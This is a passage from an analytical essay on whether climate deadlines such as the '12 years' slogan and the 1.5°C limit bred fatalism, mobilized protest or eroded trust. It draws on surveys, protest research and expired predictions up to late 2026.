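The polling firm Ipsos and the sustainability consultancy Futerra asked a more direct question in a survey of 19,520 people aged 16 to 74 in 27 countries between 18 January and 5 February 2021. According to Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide*, 20% of those under 35 thought it was "too late to fix climate change", and a smaller share of older groups did. Across all ages, 58% were optimistic about solving the problem and 31% were pessimistic.

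Ipsos published the results during the Glasgow climate summit that November, under a headline about fatalism gripping the young, although four in five young people had not said it was too late. "Fix" is also ambiguous, because a young person could reasonably think that nobody can now restore the old climate but that cutting emissions would still prevent a lot of harm. Because Ipsos surveyed people online, its participants in poorer countries were probably richer and better educated than their neighbours. Ipsos found such people more optimistic, so the poll may have understated fatalism there.

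Statistics Canada (2026) found that older Canadians were more likely than younger ones to be highly concerned about climate change, as were women and university graduates. The Ipsos and Canadian surveys cover different places and years, but together they suggest that the most worried groups are not necessarily the most fatalistic.

### Canadians guess 42%

Suzuki, a trusted public figure, appeared to endorse fatalism in his interview. Less than two months later, Ross (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,431 Canadians for *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* The survey ran from 28 August to 3 September 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.6 points.

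11–12% of Canadians identified as climate doomers, meaning they thought climate action no longer mattered. But on average, Canadians estimated that 42% of the country held this view.

Fatalism was more common among heavy users of social media. On Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, 37% of users called themselves doomers. Few Canadians use Bluesky, so this figure probably comes from a small number of people and could be quite inaccurate. The survey also can't show whether gloomy posts make people doomers or whether doomers spend more time where others share their outlook. Either way, anyone who judges public opinion from such a network will see a much higher share of fatalists than there is in the country. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Climate Justice, AI, and Technology*, which introduces the survey, suggests that fatalism may be more prominent in online discussion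 than in people's attitudes.

About 18% of Canadians remembered the headline, and 79% knew Suzuki's name. Of those who had come across the headline, 54% had discussed it with people around them, most often with frustration, helplessness and anxiety. The headline clearly did not turn a majority into doomers, but nobody knows whether it created any, because Ross had no comparable survey from before the interview.

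Part of the 30-point gap may have little to do with climate change, since people commonly overestimate the size of small groups. But people also underestimate how many of their neighbours care about climate change. Re.Climate's *Public Opinion Summary 2026 Webinar Presentation* (2026) reports that 42% of Canadians think about climate change more than once a week, but that most believe only 26% of their neighbours do. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) found in November 2025 that 64% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, and that 61% of Americans underestimated this share.

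Overestimating how many people are fatalistic could reduce action even if fatalism is rare. Somebody who thinks four in ten people have given up has less reason to expect a petition or march to succeed. In the American megastudy, the most consistently effective message began by correcting a similar mistake about how many people favour climate action. Articles warning that doomism is widespread may therefore do some harm by making fatalism look normal.

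### Did fatalism rise after 2018?

The Yale and George Mason polls show no sign that the "12 years" headlines of October 2018 convinced many Americans that it was too late. In November 2013, the nearest earlier survey to ask the question, 14% agreed that it was. The share was also 14% between 28 November and 11 December 2018, about two months after the headlines. It was 12% in both surveys in 2019, the year of the largest school strikes.

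The share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a week rose from 20% in March 2018 to 34% that December, and the share who were "very worried" about it rose from 21% to 29%. The deadline was not the only reason for these increases, since California's deadliest wildfire also struck that November. Fatalism in the deadline's first months was no higher than it had been five years earlier.

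Fatalism may have risen by a few points after 2019, but the surveys rule out a large increase. With samples of about 1,000 people, a difference of three points between two surveys could easily be chance. The 17% in April 2022 and the 16% in May 2025 are four or five points above the 2019 results, which is a little more than chance would usually produce. However, 2019 was the lowest point in the series, and the rise since 2013 is only two or three points. YouGov's figure fell by three points between 2022 and 2025, which could also be chance.

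A survey with a different question gives some support for a small, late rise. Muhlenberg College's *2023 National Energy and Environment Survey* (2023) tracks how many Americans think people should focus on adapting to a warmer climate instead of trying to stop it. The share was 29% in 2011, 30% in 2019 and 37% in 2023. But Muhlenberg's researchers see little shift over the whole period, and some people may prefer adaptation because it seems cheaper, not because they think prevention has become impossible.

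The amount of media coverage doesn't explain the later figures either. In November 2019, 56% of Americans heard about global warming in the media at least once a month and 12% thought it was too late. By May 2025 only 37% heard about it that often, and 16% thought it was too late.

None of these pollsters asked whether people had heard of a deadline, so their polls can't link fatalism to deadlines. Kennedy and Pula connect the growing pessimism among Democrats with the Trump administration's policies, including withdrawal from international climate agreements and weaker limits on power plant emissions. They did not test that explanation, and a 2030 deadline also came four years closer between 2022 and 2026. Because they compare only those two years, their figures don't show whether the change began before Trump returned to office.

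Between May and November 2025, the share of Americans who felt hopeless about global warming rose from 34% to 40%. Politics or other recent events seem more likely to explain sudden changes like this than a deadline that approaches steadily.

The weather has no simple effect on opinion either. In July 2026 the Angus Reid Institute (2026) surveyed 2,649 Canadians about wildfires and found that only 4% were hopeful that the situation would improve. Three-quarters thought climate change was making the fires worse, yet the share who called climate change a "very serious threat" to the planet had fallen from 50% to 38%.

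A pollster could test fairly cheaply whether deadlines cause fatalism by asking people what they think will happen in 2030, and then whether cutting emissions after that year would still help. If they do, people who expect a catastrophe or a point of no return in 2030 should be more likely than others to say that later cuts wouldn't help.

### Do fatalists act less?

Ben Page, the incoming chief executive of Ipsos when it published its 2021 poll, said, "If we make people fatalistic about climate change they simply will not act." But the published findings cover attitudes and include no data on whether fatalists behaved differently. Ross is more cautious and ends by calling for research on whether climate doom affects action, policy and collective mobilization.

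Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith provide some direct evidence in *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019). Using surveys from several countries, they found that people who considered climate change unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or to be willing to pay to address it. This is what Page and Mann would expect. The causation could also run the other way, because people who don't want to give up a car or pay a carbon tax have a motive to believe it's too late.

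Distress shows a different pattern. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022), in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, surveyed more than 12,000 people in 32 countries. People who were more anxious about the climate reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 of the countries and more activism in 12. They also reported worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries, so anxiety isn't something campaigners should try to create. Matthew Ballew and colleagues (2024) found a similar link between distress about climate change and collective action in the United States.

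These studies do not establish whether the distress or the activism came first. Activists read more about the climate than most people, and that could make them anxious. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that distress generally stops people from acting. One explanation, from Witte's model of fear messages, is that frightened people act when they believe that action works, and fatalists lack that belief.

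Fatalists may also change what they do rather than do less. Somebody who thinks severe warming is unavoidable might stop lobbying for emissions cuts and start organizing flood defences, as Bendell and Suzuki would recommend. A survey limited to recycling and carbon taxes would count this person as inactive.

Even if fatalism reduces action, a small rise in fatalism would barely change how many people act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of fatalists write to a politician about climate change each year, compared with 10% of everyone else. If fatalists make up 12% of the population, 9.4% of people write. If they make up 16%, 9.2% do. Fatalism would have to become far more common, or stop almost all fatalists from writing, to noticeably reduce the number of people who write.

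Mann's concern is about the smaller group of people who would otherwise be most engaged. A national poll could easily miss a change among them. If 100 organizers each bring 50 people to a march, losing ten organizers to despair means 500 fewer marchers but barely changes the share of fatalists in a country of millions. The high figure among Bluesky users is a hint that fatalism may be concentrated among people who follow the news closely, but the figure comes from a single survey, and many of those users may never have organized anything.

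## Protest, policy and campaigns after the deadlines were announced

If a deadline led a few thousand people to start organizing, a national poll would barely detect it. The best evidence that such people exist is the wave of climate protest in 2018 and 2019. Within a year of the "12 years" headlines, millions of people had marched and several parliaments had declared a climate emergency, but it is much harder to show that the deadline caused any of this.

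### Strikes and declarations

On 20 August 2018, seven weeks before the IPCC report, Greta Thunberg, then 15, began a school strike outside the Swedish parliament. She planned to continue until the general election three weeks later. After the election she kept striking on Fridays, and the pupils who copied her became a movement called Fridays for Future.

Extinction Rebellion's founders also formed their group before the report came out, in Britain in spring 2018. They launched it publicly three weeks after the headlines. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests.

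| Date | Event | Date or limit named |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2018 | Thunberg begins her strike | Swedish election day |
| 8 October 2018 | IPCC report and "12 years" headlines | 2030 |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion launches in London | Net zero by 2025 |
| 13 November 2018 | Bristol's city council declares a climate emergency | Carbon neutral by 2030 |
| 15 March 2019 | First global school strike, with more than a million people | Varied by country |
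| 1 May 2019 | Britain's House of Commons declares an emergency | 45% cut by 2030, net zero by 2050 |
| 20–27 September 2019 | Global week of strikes, with up to 7.6 million people | Varied by country |
| 28 November 2019 | European Parliament declares an emergency | The 1.5°C limit |

The strike figures come from the organizers, who had a reason to count generously. The September total also covers several days, so it may include some people twice. Even at half that number, the September strikes would be one of the largest climate protests ever.

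Climate emergency declarations also began before the slogan. Darebin council in Melbourne made the first in December 2016. By the end of 2019, more than 1,000 governments had followed, most of them local councils.

The word "emergency" may have suited campaigners better than "crisis". Wilson and Orlove note that a crisis can unfold regardless of what anyone does, while an emergency implies that there is still time to prevent the harm. A deadline implies this too, and specifies how much time is left. But many emergency declarations committed governments to very little. Canada's House of Commons declared an emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline.

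### How protesters and politicians used the number

Thunberg used the deadline in several of her best-known speeches, and its meaning changed between them. In January 2019 she told business leaders in Davos that the world was less than 12 years from being unable to undo its mistakes. In April she told British politicians that 2030 was 10 years, 252 days and 10 hours away. Around then, she said, humanity would set off an irreversible chain reaction that would probably end civilization as we know it, unless emissions had at least halved. Myles Allen had rejected a similar reading of the deadline that same month.

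By September Thunberg had moved nearer to the IPCC's figures. She told the United Nations that less than 350 billion tonnes of the carbon budget remained and that it would run out in under eight and a half years at current emissions (350 divided by 42 billion tonnes a year). She also objected that halving emissions in ten years would give only a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C.

In the United States, children from the Sunrise Movement met Senator Dianne Feinstein in February 2019. One told her that scientists had given the world 12 years to turn things around, and Feinstein replied that this would not happen in ten. The children cited the deadline to urge faster action, but she took it as a target nobody could meet. The Green New Deal resolution, which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced that month, used the deadline as the basis for a proposed ten-year national programme.

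The protest groups' formal demands relied less on the 12-year deadline than the speeches did. Extinction Rebellion wanted Britain to reach net zero by 2025, five years before that deadline and 25 years before the date in the IPCC's pathways. Fridays for Future in Germany asked for an end to coal power by 2030 and net zero by 2035. These are dates in a plan, the kind Sou defended against Asayama and colleagues.

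### What the strikers said

Researchers surveyed strikers for a project called *Protest for a Future* by going through the crowds and inviting people to fill in a questionnaire. Mattias Wahlström and colleagues covered 13 European cities on 15 March 2019, and Joost de Moor and colleagues covered 19 cities around the world that September.

The school pupils at the March strikes were mostly girls. Many were protesting for the first time, and friends and schoolmates had often brought them along. Many said Thunberg had influenced their decision to come. Worry, anger and frustration were common, yet Wahlström and colleagues described the strikers' attitude to the future as hopeful. Witte's model of fear messages would predict this combination among people who act.

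The surveys cannot show that the deadline left young people in general hopeful, because the researchers questioned only those who came to the marches. Pupils who took "12 years" to mean that everything was lost would probably have stayed away. If, for example, the slogan brought 50 extra pupils from a school to a march and discouraged another 50 from ever going, a survey of the march would find the 50 hopeful newcomers but miss the 50 who were discouraged.

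People also find it difficult to say what moved them. A striker who named Thunberg might have been responding to her example, to the 12-year deadline in her speech or to a friend who shared the video. Anandita Sabherwal and colleagues (2021) looked for a "Greta Thunberg effect" in a survey of about 1,300 American adults. Those who knew more about Thunberg were more willing to act with others on climate change and more confident that acting together would work. But people who already cared about the climate were also more likely to have heard of her.

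### Would it have happened anyway?

The headlines did not start the movement, since Thunberg was already striking and Extinction Rebellion was already planning when they appeared. The slogan could still have helped both to grow. Nearly all the growth came after October 2018, but so did several other possible causes.

Thunberg's example is the most obvious rival explanation for the protests. A lone teenager outside a parliament is easy to understand and copy, and journalists were eager to cover the story. Elections also mattered. Her first strike was aimed at an election, Democrats won the US House of Representatives in November 2018, and Europeans elected a new parliament in May 2019. These elections gave campaigners candidates to press and gave journalists a reason to cover the campaigners.

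Extreme weather may also have raised concern about the climate in 2018. Northern Europe had an exceptionally hot and dry summer, with large forest fires in Sweden, and California's deadliest wildfire came that November. Polls from 2026 show how much a summer can raise concern without any new deadline. The share of people in France who were "very worried" about climate change rose from 28% in April to 42% in August, according to Federalna's *Istraživanje otkrilo paradoks* (2026), a Bosnian news report on a YouGov poll. In Germany it rose from 27% to 40%, then fell back to 31%.

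Ipsos' *3 in 4 Britons (74%) concerned about climate change today* (2026) reports that 74% of people in Britain were concerned about climate change in early August 2026, and that 69% remembered being concerned before the summer. More than half said the weather had disrupted their daily lives. People who are worried now may misremember having been worried before, so the true rise could be larger than five points. The German figures suggest that concern after a heatwave can fade within months. The movement of 2018 kept growing through the following winter and spring, which hot weather alone doesn't explain well.

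To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare places as well as dates. Some local newspapers repeated "12 years" more often than others. Suppose that turnout at strikes rose from 10 to 60 per 10,000 residents in towns where the slogan was common, and from 10 to 45 in similar towns where it was rare. The slogan might then account for the extra 15 per 10,000, and the other 35 would need another explanation. The towns would need to have had similar politics beforehand, because newspapers with environmentalist readers probably printed the slogan more often.

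The same method could test the rival explanations. If heat was the main cause, strikes should have grown most where the summer was hottest. If elections were, strikes should have grown less in countries without one. If Thunberg had an influence, strikes should have grown in the days after she visited a city or one of her speeches spread in the local language. Photographs of placards could show how many strikers wrote a number on them, though a popular placard may only show what people had heard, not why they joined.

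In *The Power of Youth* (2022), the economist Marc Fabel and his colleagues used local differences of this kind to measure the effects of the strikes in Germany. They estimated participation from mobile phone data and found that the Green Party gained more votes where more young people had taken part. They argue that some pupils changed their parents' minds. This is good evidence that the protests mattered politically. If a deadline helped draw people to the protests, it contributed to that effect, but how much is unknown.

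The process that led to Britain's net zero law began with the IPCC report, before the protests. Ministers asked their official climate advisers to reconsider the country's target on 15 October 2018, a week after the report and before Extinction Rebellion had launched. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050 on 2 May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. By then protesters had held mass protests in London and the Commons had declared a climate emergency, which probably made the law easier to pass. The law's 2050 date came from the IPCC's pathways rather than the 12-year deadline.

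### After 2019

The pandemic halted mass climate strikes in March 2020, and they never fully recovered. Organizers counted about 100,000 people at the march during the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021 and about 75,000 at one in New York in September 2023, far below the millions who turned out in September 2019. Extinction Rebellion said at the start of 2023 that it would move away from public disruption. Fridays for Future activists were still protesting in November 2026, at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey.

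Protest fell as 2030 approached, though it should have grown if a shrinking time limit kept mobilizing people. This is only a rough test, because lockdowns, inflation and war came in the same period. In *European attitudes to climate change, net zero and renewable energy*, Learmonth (2026) blames those three for climate's fall in voters' priorities, which came after 2019 and lasted several years.

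Climate change lost priority to other worries, but most people had neither stopped worrying about it nor become sceptics. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) analysed data from Eilers and colleagues' April 2024 survey of 7,819 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. About 10% or fewer in each country said that climate change was not a big issue and needed no action, much as in 2020.

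Priorities have since moved again. Mandate Research polled people in eight EU countries, Britain and the United States in August 2026, during a heatwave. According to Learmonth, more people than a year earlier put climate change among their top three issues in every country except Sweden. In the same poll, people were more likely to say that environmental policies had left ordinary people worse off than better off. Even in Hungary, which had the largest share answering "better off", 44% said worse off and 32% said better off. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions face voter backlash as energy bills soar* (2026) describes a similar mix of continued worry and falling faith in EU green policies.

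### What the Climate Clock achieved

The Climate Clock went up in September 2020, after the largest strikes, so it cannot have caused them. Its makers had already built Thunberg a portable version in 2019, and campaigners later installed clocks in other cities, including Seoul. No well-known study has measured whether these clocks changed people's behavior.

The available figures do not show whether the countdown clocks mobilized people. The number of clocks measures the campaign's reach. The lifelines displayed beside the countdown, such as renewable energy's share, are global measures that would rise with cheaper solar panels even if nobody looked at the clocks. A crowd that gathers to watch the years change shows that some people care about the clock, but they probably already cared about the climate.

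Because the clocks went up at different times, a researcher could compare each city with similar cities that had none. The researcher could measure petition signatures, donations to local climate groups and messages to politicians. Any effect of the countdown would probably be small, and the researcher would have to separate it from the effects of the speeches and other events that often accompany a clock's unveiling.

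### The 1.5°C limit slips away

In October 2026, the climate movement had to explain a missed target. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which publishes a yearly report on the gap between countries' planned emissions and the emissions their temperature goals allow, announced on 21 October that exceeding 1.5°C was "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

Scientists had said that staying below 1.5°C required very large emissions cuts, and the option disappeared because governments did not make them, which differs from a forecast failing. Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Their growth had slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, but meeting the deadline announced in 2018 required a steep fall. Long-term warming has not quite crossed the limit, which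 UNEP defines by averages over several decades. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, expects it to do so around 2030.

UNEP replaced the old goal with a path in which warming exceeds 1.5°C, peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. It calls this the lowest possible overshoot. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, gives a 66% chance of keeping to that peak and about a 50% chance of the return. Emissions would have to fall from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. Countries' current pledges would cut them by only 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

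The well-known 45% figure still appears five years later. It is not equivalent to the 2018 milestone, which covered only carbon dioxide and used a 2010 baseline, but a newspaper reader could understandably think that the deadline had simply moved.

In one respect, the deadline had moved. UNEP's previous 1.5°C pathway assumed that cuts began in 2020, and countries' most ambitious pledges would leave emissions in 2035 25 billion tonnes above it. The new pathway starts in 2025 and allows warming to overshoot 1.5°C, which reduces the gap to 16 billion tonnes. The gap shrank by 9 billion tonnes because the pathway changed, not because countries cut emissions. Asayama and colleagues had warned in 2019 that governments might push back a tight deadline in this way.

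UNEP had a good reason to change the measure, since a pathway that required cuts in 2020 is no use to a government in 2026. It also openly plotted the old pathway beside the new one. But a return by 2100 is a promise on behalf of people who are mostly not yet born, and it depends on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Today's politicians can answer only for the nearer dates of 2030 and 2035.

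### "Dead", "no longer viable" or "still within reach"

Within a day, accounts of the news differed. UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, declared the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable" in the headline of *Climate* (2026). UNEP, another UN body, insisted that the new path still fitted the Paris Agreement and that its call to governments was "fundamentally unchanged". Shah quotes Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, as saying that the world could still achieve the agreement's goals, but that every delay made this less likely.

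Both versions are defensible. The goal of never passing 1.5°C can no longer be met, but the agreement also includes the goal of staying well below 2°C, which a peak of 1.7°C would meet.

Campaigners and the press were similarly divided. The headline of Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026) quotes a call for more effort, then says the target "is dead". The Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American campaign group, updated its explainer *1.5 Degrees of Global Warming* (Bergen, 2025) on 2 November under the line "The end goal remains the same". The *Financial Times* columnist Pilita Clark wrote that the first summit in the age of overshoot raised "sobering questions for the climate movement". Her column appeared in Singapore as *Earth has surpassed global warming targets* (Clark, 2026), although Climate Action Tracker estimates that long-term warming will not pass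 the target until several years later.

Some researchers replaced the lost limit with a new point of no return. On 12 November, Climate Action Tracker warned of an "irrecoverable overshoot" unless governments cut emissions quickly. But its figures show that warming depends on how much governments do. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports that today's policies lead to 2.7°C by 2100, while meeting every pledge and net zero target would hold warming to 1.9°C. The smallest overshoot still possible requires emissions to fall by about 4% a year until 2030 and then by 7% a year in the early 2030s. The later rate is roughly the drop in fossil fuel carbon emissions caused by the 2020 lockdowns, repeated every year.

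Bill Hare, head of Climate Analytics, one of the institutes behind the tracker, warned most clearly against fatalism. He told Beament that the approaching breach "cannot be an excuse to open the door to defeatism", because every further increment of warming has more serious consequences. The article's headline uses the word "cliff", although Hare describes harm that worsens gradually. The *Guardian*'s report of October 2018 had the same mismatch between headline and text.

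Hare had offered a replacement goal the day before the tracker's warning. In Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary*, he called the height and length of the overshoot "a political choice", and his institute set out how governments could stop warming at 1.7°C and return below 1.5°C by 2100. Their message fits the advice from research on fear messages fairly closely, because they admit the loss and then explain what people can still do. But the public has to accept a more complicated story than "12 years". People have less reason to despair at passing a limit if the world can later return below it, though perhaps they also have less reason to hurry beforehand.

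### Did the public give up?

If many people had believed that passing 1.5°C meant sudden catastrophe, fatalism should have risen sharply at the news that the world would pass it. YouGov's question about whether it is too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change comes closest to testing this. The table gives the lowest and highest national results in three European polls. The two latest cover Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the earliest also includes Sweden.

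| Poll | Worried about climate change | Can avoid the worst, with drastic change | Already too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an earlier climate summit | 65–84% | – | 9–20% |
| Before COP30, 2025 | 62–76% | 46–65% | 8–19% |
| Before COP31, 2026 | 65–83% | 45–63% | 11–24% |

In 2026, as in 2025, the most common view was that people could still avoid the worst effects of climate change, but only by changing course drastically. YouGov's *Ahead of COP31, where do Europeans stand on climate change?* leads with that finding. The 2026 figures come from Federalna, the 2025 figures from YouGov, and the earliest from a previous YouGov survey.

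Fatalism may have risen a little. The lowest national figure rose by three points in a year and the highest by five. YouGov surveyed more than 8,700 people in 2025 (Euronews, 2025), or somewhat over 1,000 in a typical country. With samples of that size, two polls can differ by three or four points by chance. The lowest and highest figures are also a poor guide to the average, because a single country can set either one.

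Even a real rise might be unrelated to the UN's announcement. YouGov published its results just before the summit opened on 9 November, less than three weeks after the announcement, so some or all of the participants may have answered before the UN made it. They had also just lived through a summer of record heat.

For a proper test, researchers would ask the same people the question again in early 2027, and also ask whether they had heard that the world will pass 1.5°C. They should also ask those who say "too late" whether they mean too late to stay within the limit or too late to prevent the damage.

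Resistance to policies that would affect people personally currently looks like a bigger obstacle than despair. In the 2026 poll, people in all six countries supported planting trees and taxing large polluters, but opposed higher fuel duty, taxes on air tickets, limits on meat and dairy, and a ban on making petrol and diesel cars. Most Europeans agree that avoiding the worst effects of climate change requires drastic action, but many of them reject the measures that would affect them most.

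## Expired deadlines and the charge of crying wolf

Many dates given in climate warnings have already passed, and critics of climate policy collect them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank in Washington that opposes most climate regulation, published a well-known list, *Wrong Again*, of warnings made between 1967 and 2014. CEI argues that people in respected positions kept naming dates for environmental disaster, that none of the disasters due so far has happened, and that the journalists who reported the warnings rarely reported the failures. President Trump made a cruder version of the charge at the United Nations in September 2025, when he said the UN's climate predictions were wrong and that "stupid people" had made them, according to Axios' *Greatest con job* (2025).

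Several entries on the list, such as a forecast of famine by 1975 and newspaper stories about a coming ice age, have nothing to do with global warming. Others are fair, including five failed predictions that the Arctic would be ice-free by some year between 2013 and 2018.

### What the original statements said

One of the most quoted warnings dates from June 1989, when Noel Brown, director of the UN Environment Programme's New York office, spoke to the Associated Press. The AP reported that rising seas could wipe entire nations "off the face of the Earth" if governments did not reverse global warming by 2000. CEI shortens this to rising seas obliterating nations by 2000, which turns the deadline for action into the date of the flooding. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) traced the AP article's figures to studies of what one or two metres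 of sea level rise would do to places such as Bangladesh. None of those studies projected such a rise by 2000 or contained Brown's deadline.

Brown was wrong, but he did not make the forecast that CEI attributes to him. He said governments had ten years before the greenhouse effect went beyond human control. They missed the deadline, yet people can still largely stop the warming by bringing carbon dioxide emissions to zero. An action deadline can therefore be wrong even if no visible event was due on its date. With the 1.5°C limit, by contrast, the option that scientists said would disappear did disappear, as the UN confirmed in October 2026.

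In March 2009 Prince Charles told an audience in Rio de Janeiro that people had "less than one hundred months to alter our behaviour" before risking catastrophic climate change (*Less Than 100 Months to Act*). Four months later, according to The Washington Times (2015), he told a newspaper that 96 months remained to avoid "irretrievable climate and ecosystem collapse". As the hundred months ran out in 2017, the columnist Charles Moore joked in *Will Prince Charles's 'climate collapse' prediction come true?* that everyone was doomed and the coming general election was therefore pretty pointless.

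The joke depends on treating the end of the countdown as the end of the world, which the prince had not predicted. But Moore also noticed that in 2015 the prince gave a figure of 35 years, which moved the date from 2017 to about 2050. Emissions had risen since 2009, so anyone who had taken the first figure seriously could reasonably ask why there was now more time.

The Arctic forecasts are a simpler case because they predicted when an event would happen, and they were wrong. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, predicted that the Arctic would be free of ice in late summer by 2015–16, as Carbon Brief reported. In 2016 he changed the date to 2017 or 2018. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. At its lowest point in September 2026, the ice covered 4.60 million square kilometres, according to the US National Snow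 and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026).

Other scientists had rejected Wadhams' dates at the time. On Science Feedback, a site where researchers review news stories, one reviewer called an ice-free Arctic within two years extremely unlikely and expected it in 30 to 40 years. Another, Alexis Berg of Harvard, complained that Wadhams made a similar claim almost every year. Newspapers could have printed other scientists' estimates alongside his. The ice has shrunk, and the 20 lowest minimums in nearly 48 years of satellite records all come from the last 20 years. But few people reading the headlines between 2008 and 2026 would have guessed that the minimum would be the same in both years.

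CEI's list also includes a 1974 warning that damage to the ozone layer was a "great peril to life". Governments responded to the ozone warnings with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals responsible. When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm. The fair test is whether the harm would have come if nobody had acted, which can't be determined from a list of dates.

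### Thunberg's deleted post

On 21 June 2018, before she began her school strike, Greta Thunberg posted a link to a news article with a sentence from it. She deleted the post in March 2023, and critics said she had predicted the world would end that year. The claim had changed several times before they repeated it.

| When | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | James Anderson, a Harvard atmospheric chemist, by his own account | At the current rate of loss, no floating Arctic ice will remain by 2022 |
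| 15 January 2018 | *Forbes* | Industry needs a wartime-style transformation within five years, and the Arctic will almost certainly have no permanent ice after 2022 |
| 19 February 2018 | Grit Post, a news site that has since closed | Humans will go extinct if they don't fix climate change by 2023 |
| 21 June 2018 | Thunberg, quoting Grit Post | Climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years |
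| March 2023 | Critics | Thunberg said the world would end in 2023 |

Jeff McMahon's *Forbes* article, *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change*, gives an action deadline and an arrival date but does not predict extinction. Grit Post added the extinction but gave no date for it. The critics then treated the deadline as the date of the extinction. Snopes records that Charlie Kirk, the founder of the conservative group Turning Point USA, enjoyed the idea that Thunberg had deleted the post "after world does not end". According to FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023), Donald Trump Jr. told his followers on the fifth anniversary of her post that her predicted "beginning of the end" was due that day. More than 99,000 people liked his post.

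Thunberg's post set a deadline for giving up fossil fuels but no date for human extinction, so the world's survival in 2023 did not contradict it. That is a weak defence because the claim had no scientific basis. Anderson called it a "complete fabrication" of what he had said.

Anderson's own statement about the ice, which readers can check, has received less attention. Floating ice did remain after 2022. He had assumed that ice would keep disappearing at the recent rate, but the loss slowed. In 2023 he explained that the Greenland ice mass protects the last 15 to 20% of the floating ice. That may be right, but the forecast as he recounts it did not include this effect. Fact-checkers are right to reject the end-of-the-world version, but a sceptic who looks further will find that a Harvard professor got the date for the ice wrong.

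### Rode and Fischbeck's 79 predictions

Individual cases can't show how common such failures are. Rode and Fischbeck's *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019) contains 79 predictions of climate catastrophe by public figures, found through internet searches. Their *Apocalypse now?* (2021) analyses the list. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon, their university, 48 of the 79 predictions (61%) had expired by the end of 2020, and all of those were wrong.

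In the same summary, the predicted catastrophe was on average 22 years away for the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 years away for the 68 made later. If forecasters had been tracking a real event, the interval should have shrunk as it approached, since a catastrophe 22 years away in 1990 would have been two years away in 2010. With only 11 early predictions the comparison is rough, but it fits Oliver Geden's worry that policymakers would come to believe it is always five minutes to midnight.

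About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned it far more often than other speakers, and that predictions that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. They suggest that the media may favor speakers from outside science because those speakers sound more certain. If so, the public mostly hears the dates that are most likely to embarrass someone later. They also argue that scientists who try to appear unanimous may make a catastrophe sound more serious but damage their own credibility.

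The count of 48 failures has limitations. The university's summary names Prince Charles among the repeat offenders, but his hundred months were a deadline for action, so their passing without catastrophe does not show that he was wrong. Predictions that attracted ridicule are also easier to find online than predictions that people forgot. And as Rode and Fischbeck point out, people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only when it fails, because one that fully came true would leave nobody to record it.

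Routine climate forecasts have a much better record. Hausfather and colleagues (2019) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the team adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The scientists who made these projections are mostly not the people who named dates for the apocalypse, but listeners may not distinguish between the two groups.

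### What a missed date should do to trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows how far a listener's trust in a source should fall after one wrong prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable source's dated predictions are wrong 30% of the time and an unreliable source's are wrong 90% of the time. A listener starts out 80% sure that a source is reliable, and then one of its predictions turns out wrong. The chance that the source is reliable and wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance that it is unreliable and wrong is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The listener should now be 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18) ≈ 57% sure that the source is reliable.

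A second listener starts at 30%. The same steps give 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.63), or about 13%.

| What the source does | Listener who began at 80% | Listener who began at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses one date | 57% | 13% |
| Misses two dates | 31% | 5% |
| Misses one date, then gets one right | 90% | 50% |

The listener who trusted the source loses more trust, 23 percentage points against 17 or 18, because there was more to lose. But after one miss, the trusting listener still thinks the source is probably reliable and the other still thinks it probably isn't, so a yes-or-no poll about trust would find no change. After a second miss, the trusting listener would switch to "no", so steady polls after one expired deadline would not prove that the next one would be harmless.

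This assumes both listeners agree that the source's prediction failed. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a listener who understood it as a deadline for action has seen no evidence against the source and stays at 80%. A listener who thought it was the date of a catastrophe falls from 30% to 13%. The gap between them widens from 50 points to 67, although both heard the same warning.

Listeners may also blame the wrong people. IPCC authors publicly rejected the "12 years" slogan, but someone who thinks of scientists, princes and protesters as a single source will blame the scientists for everyone's failed predictions.

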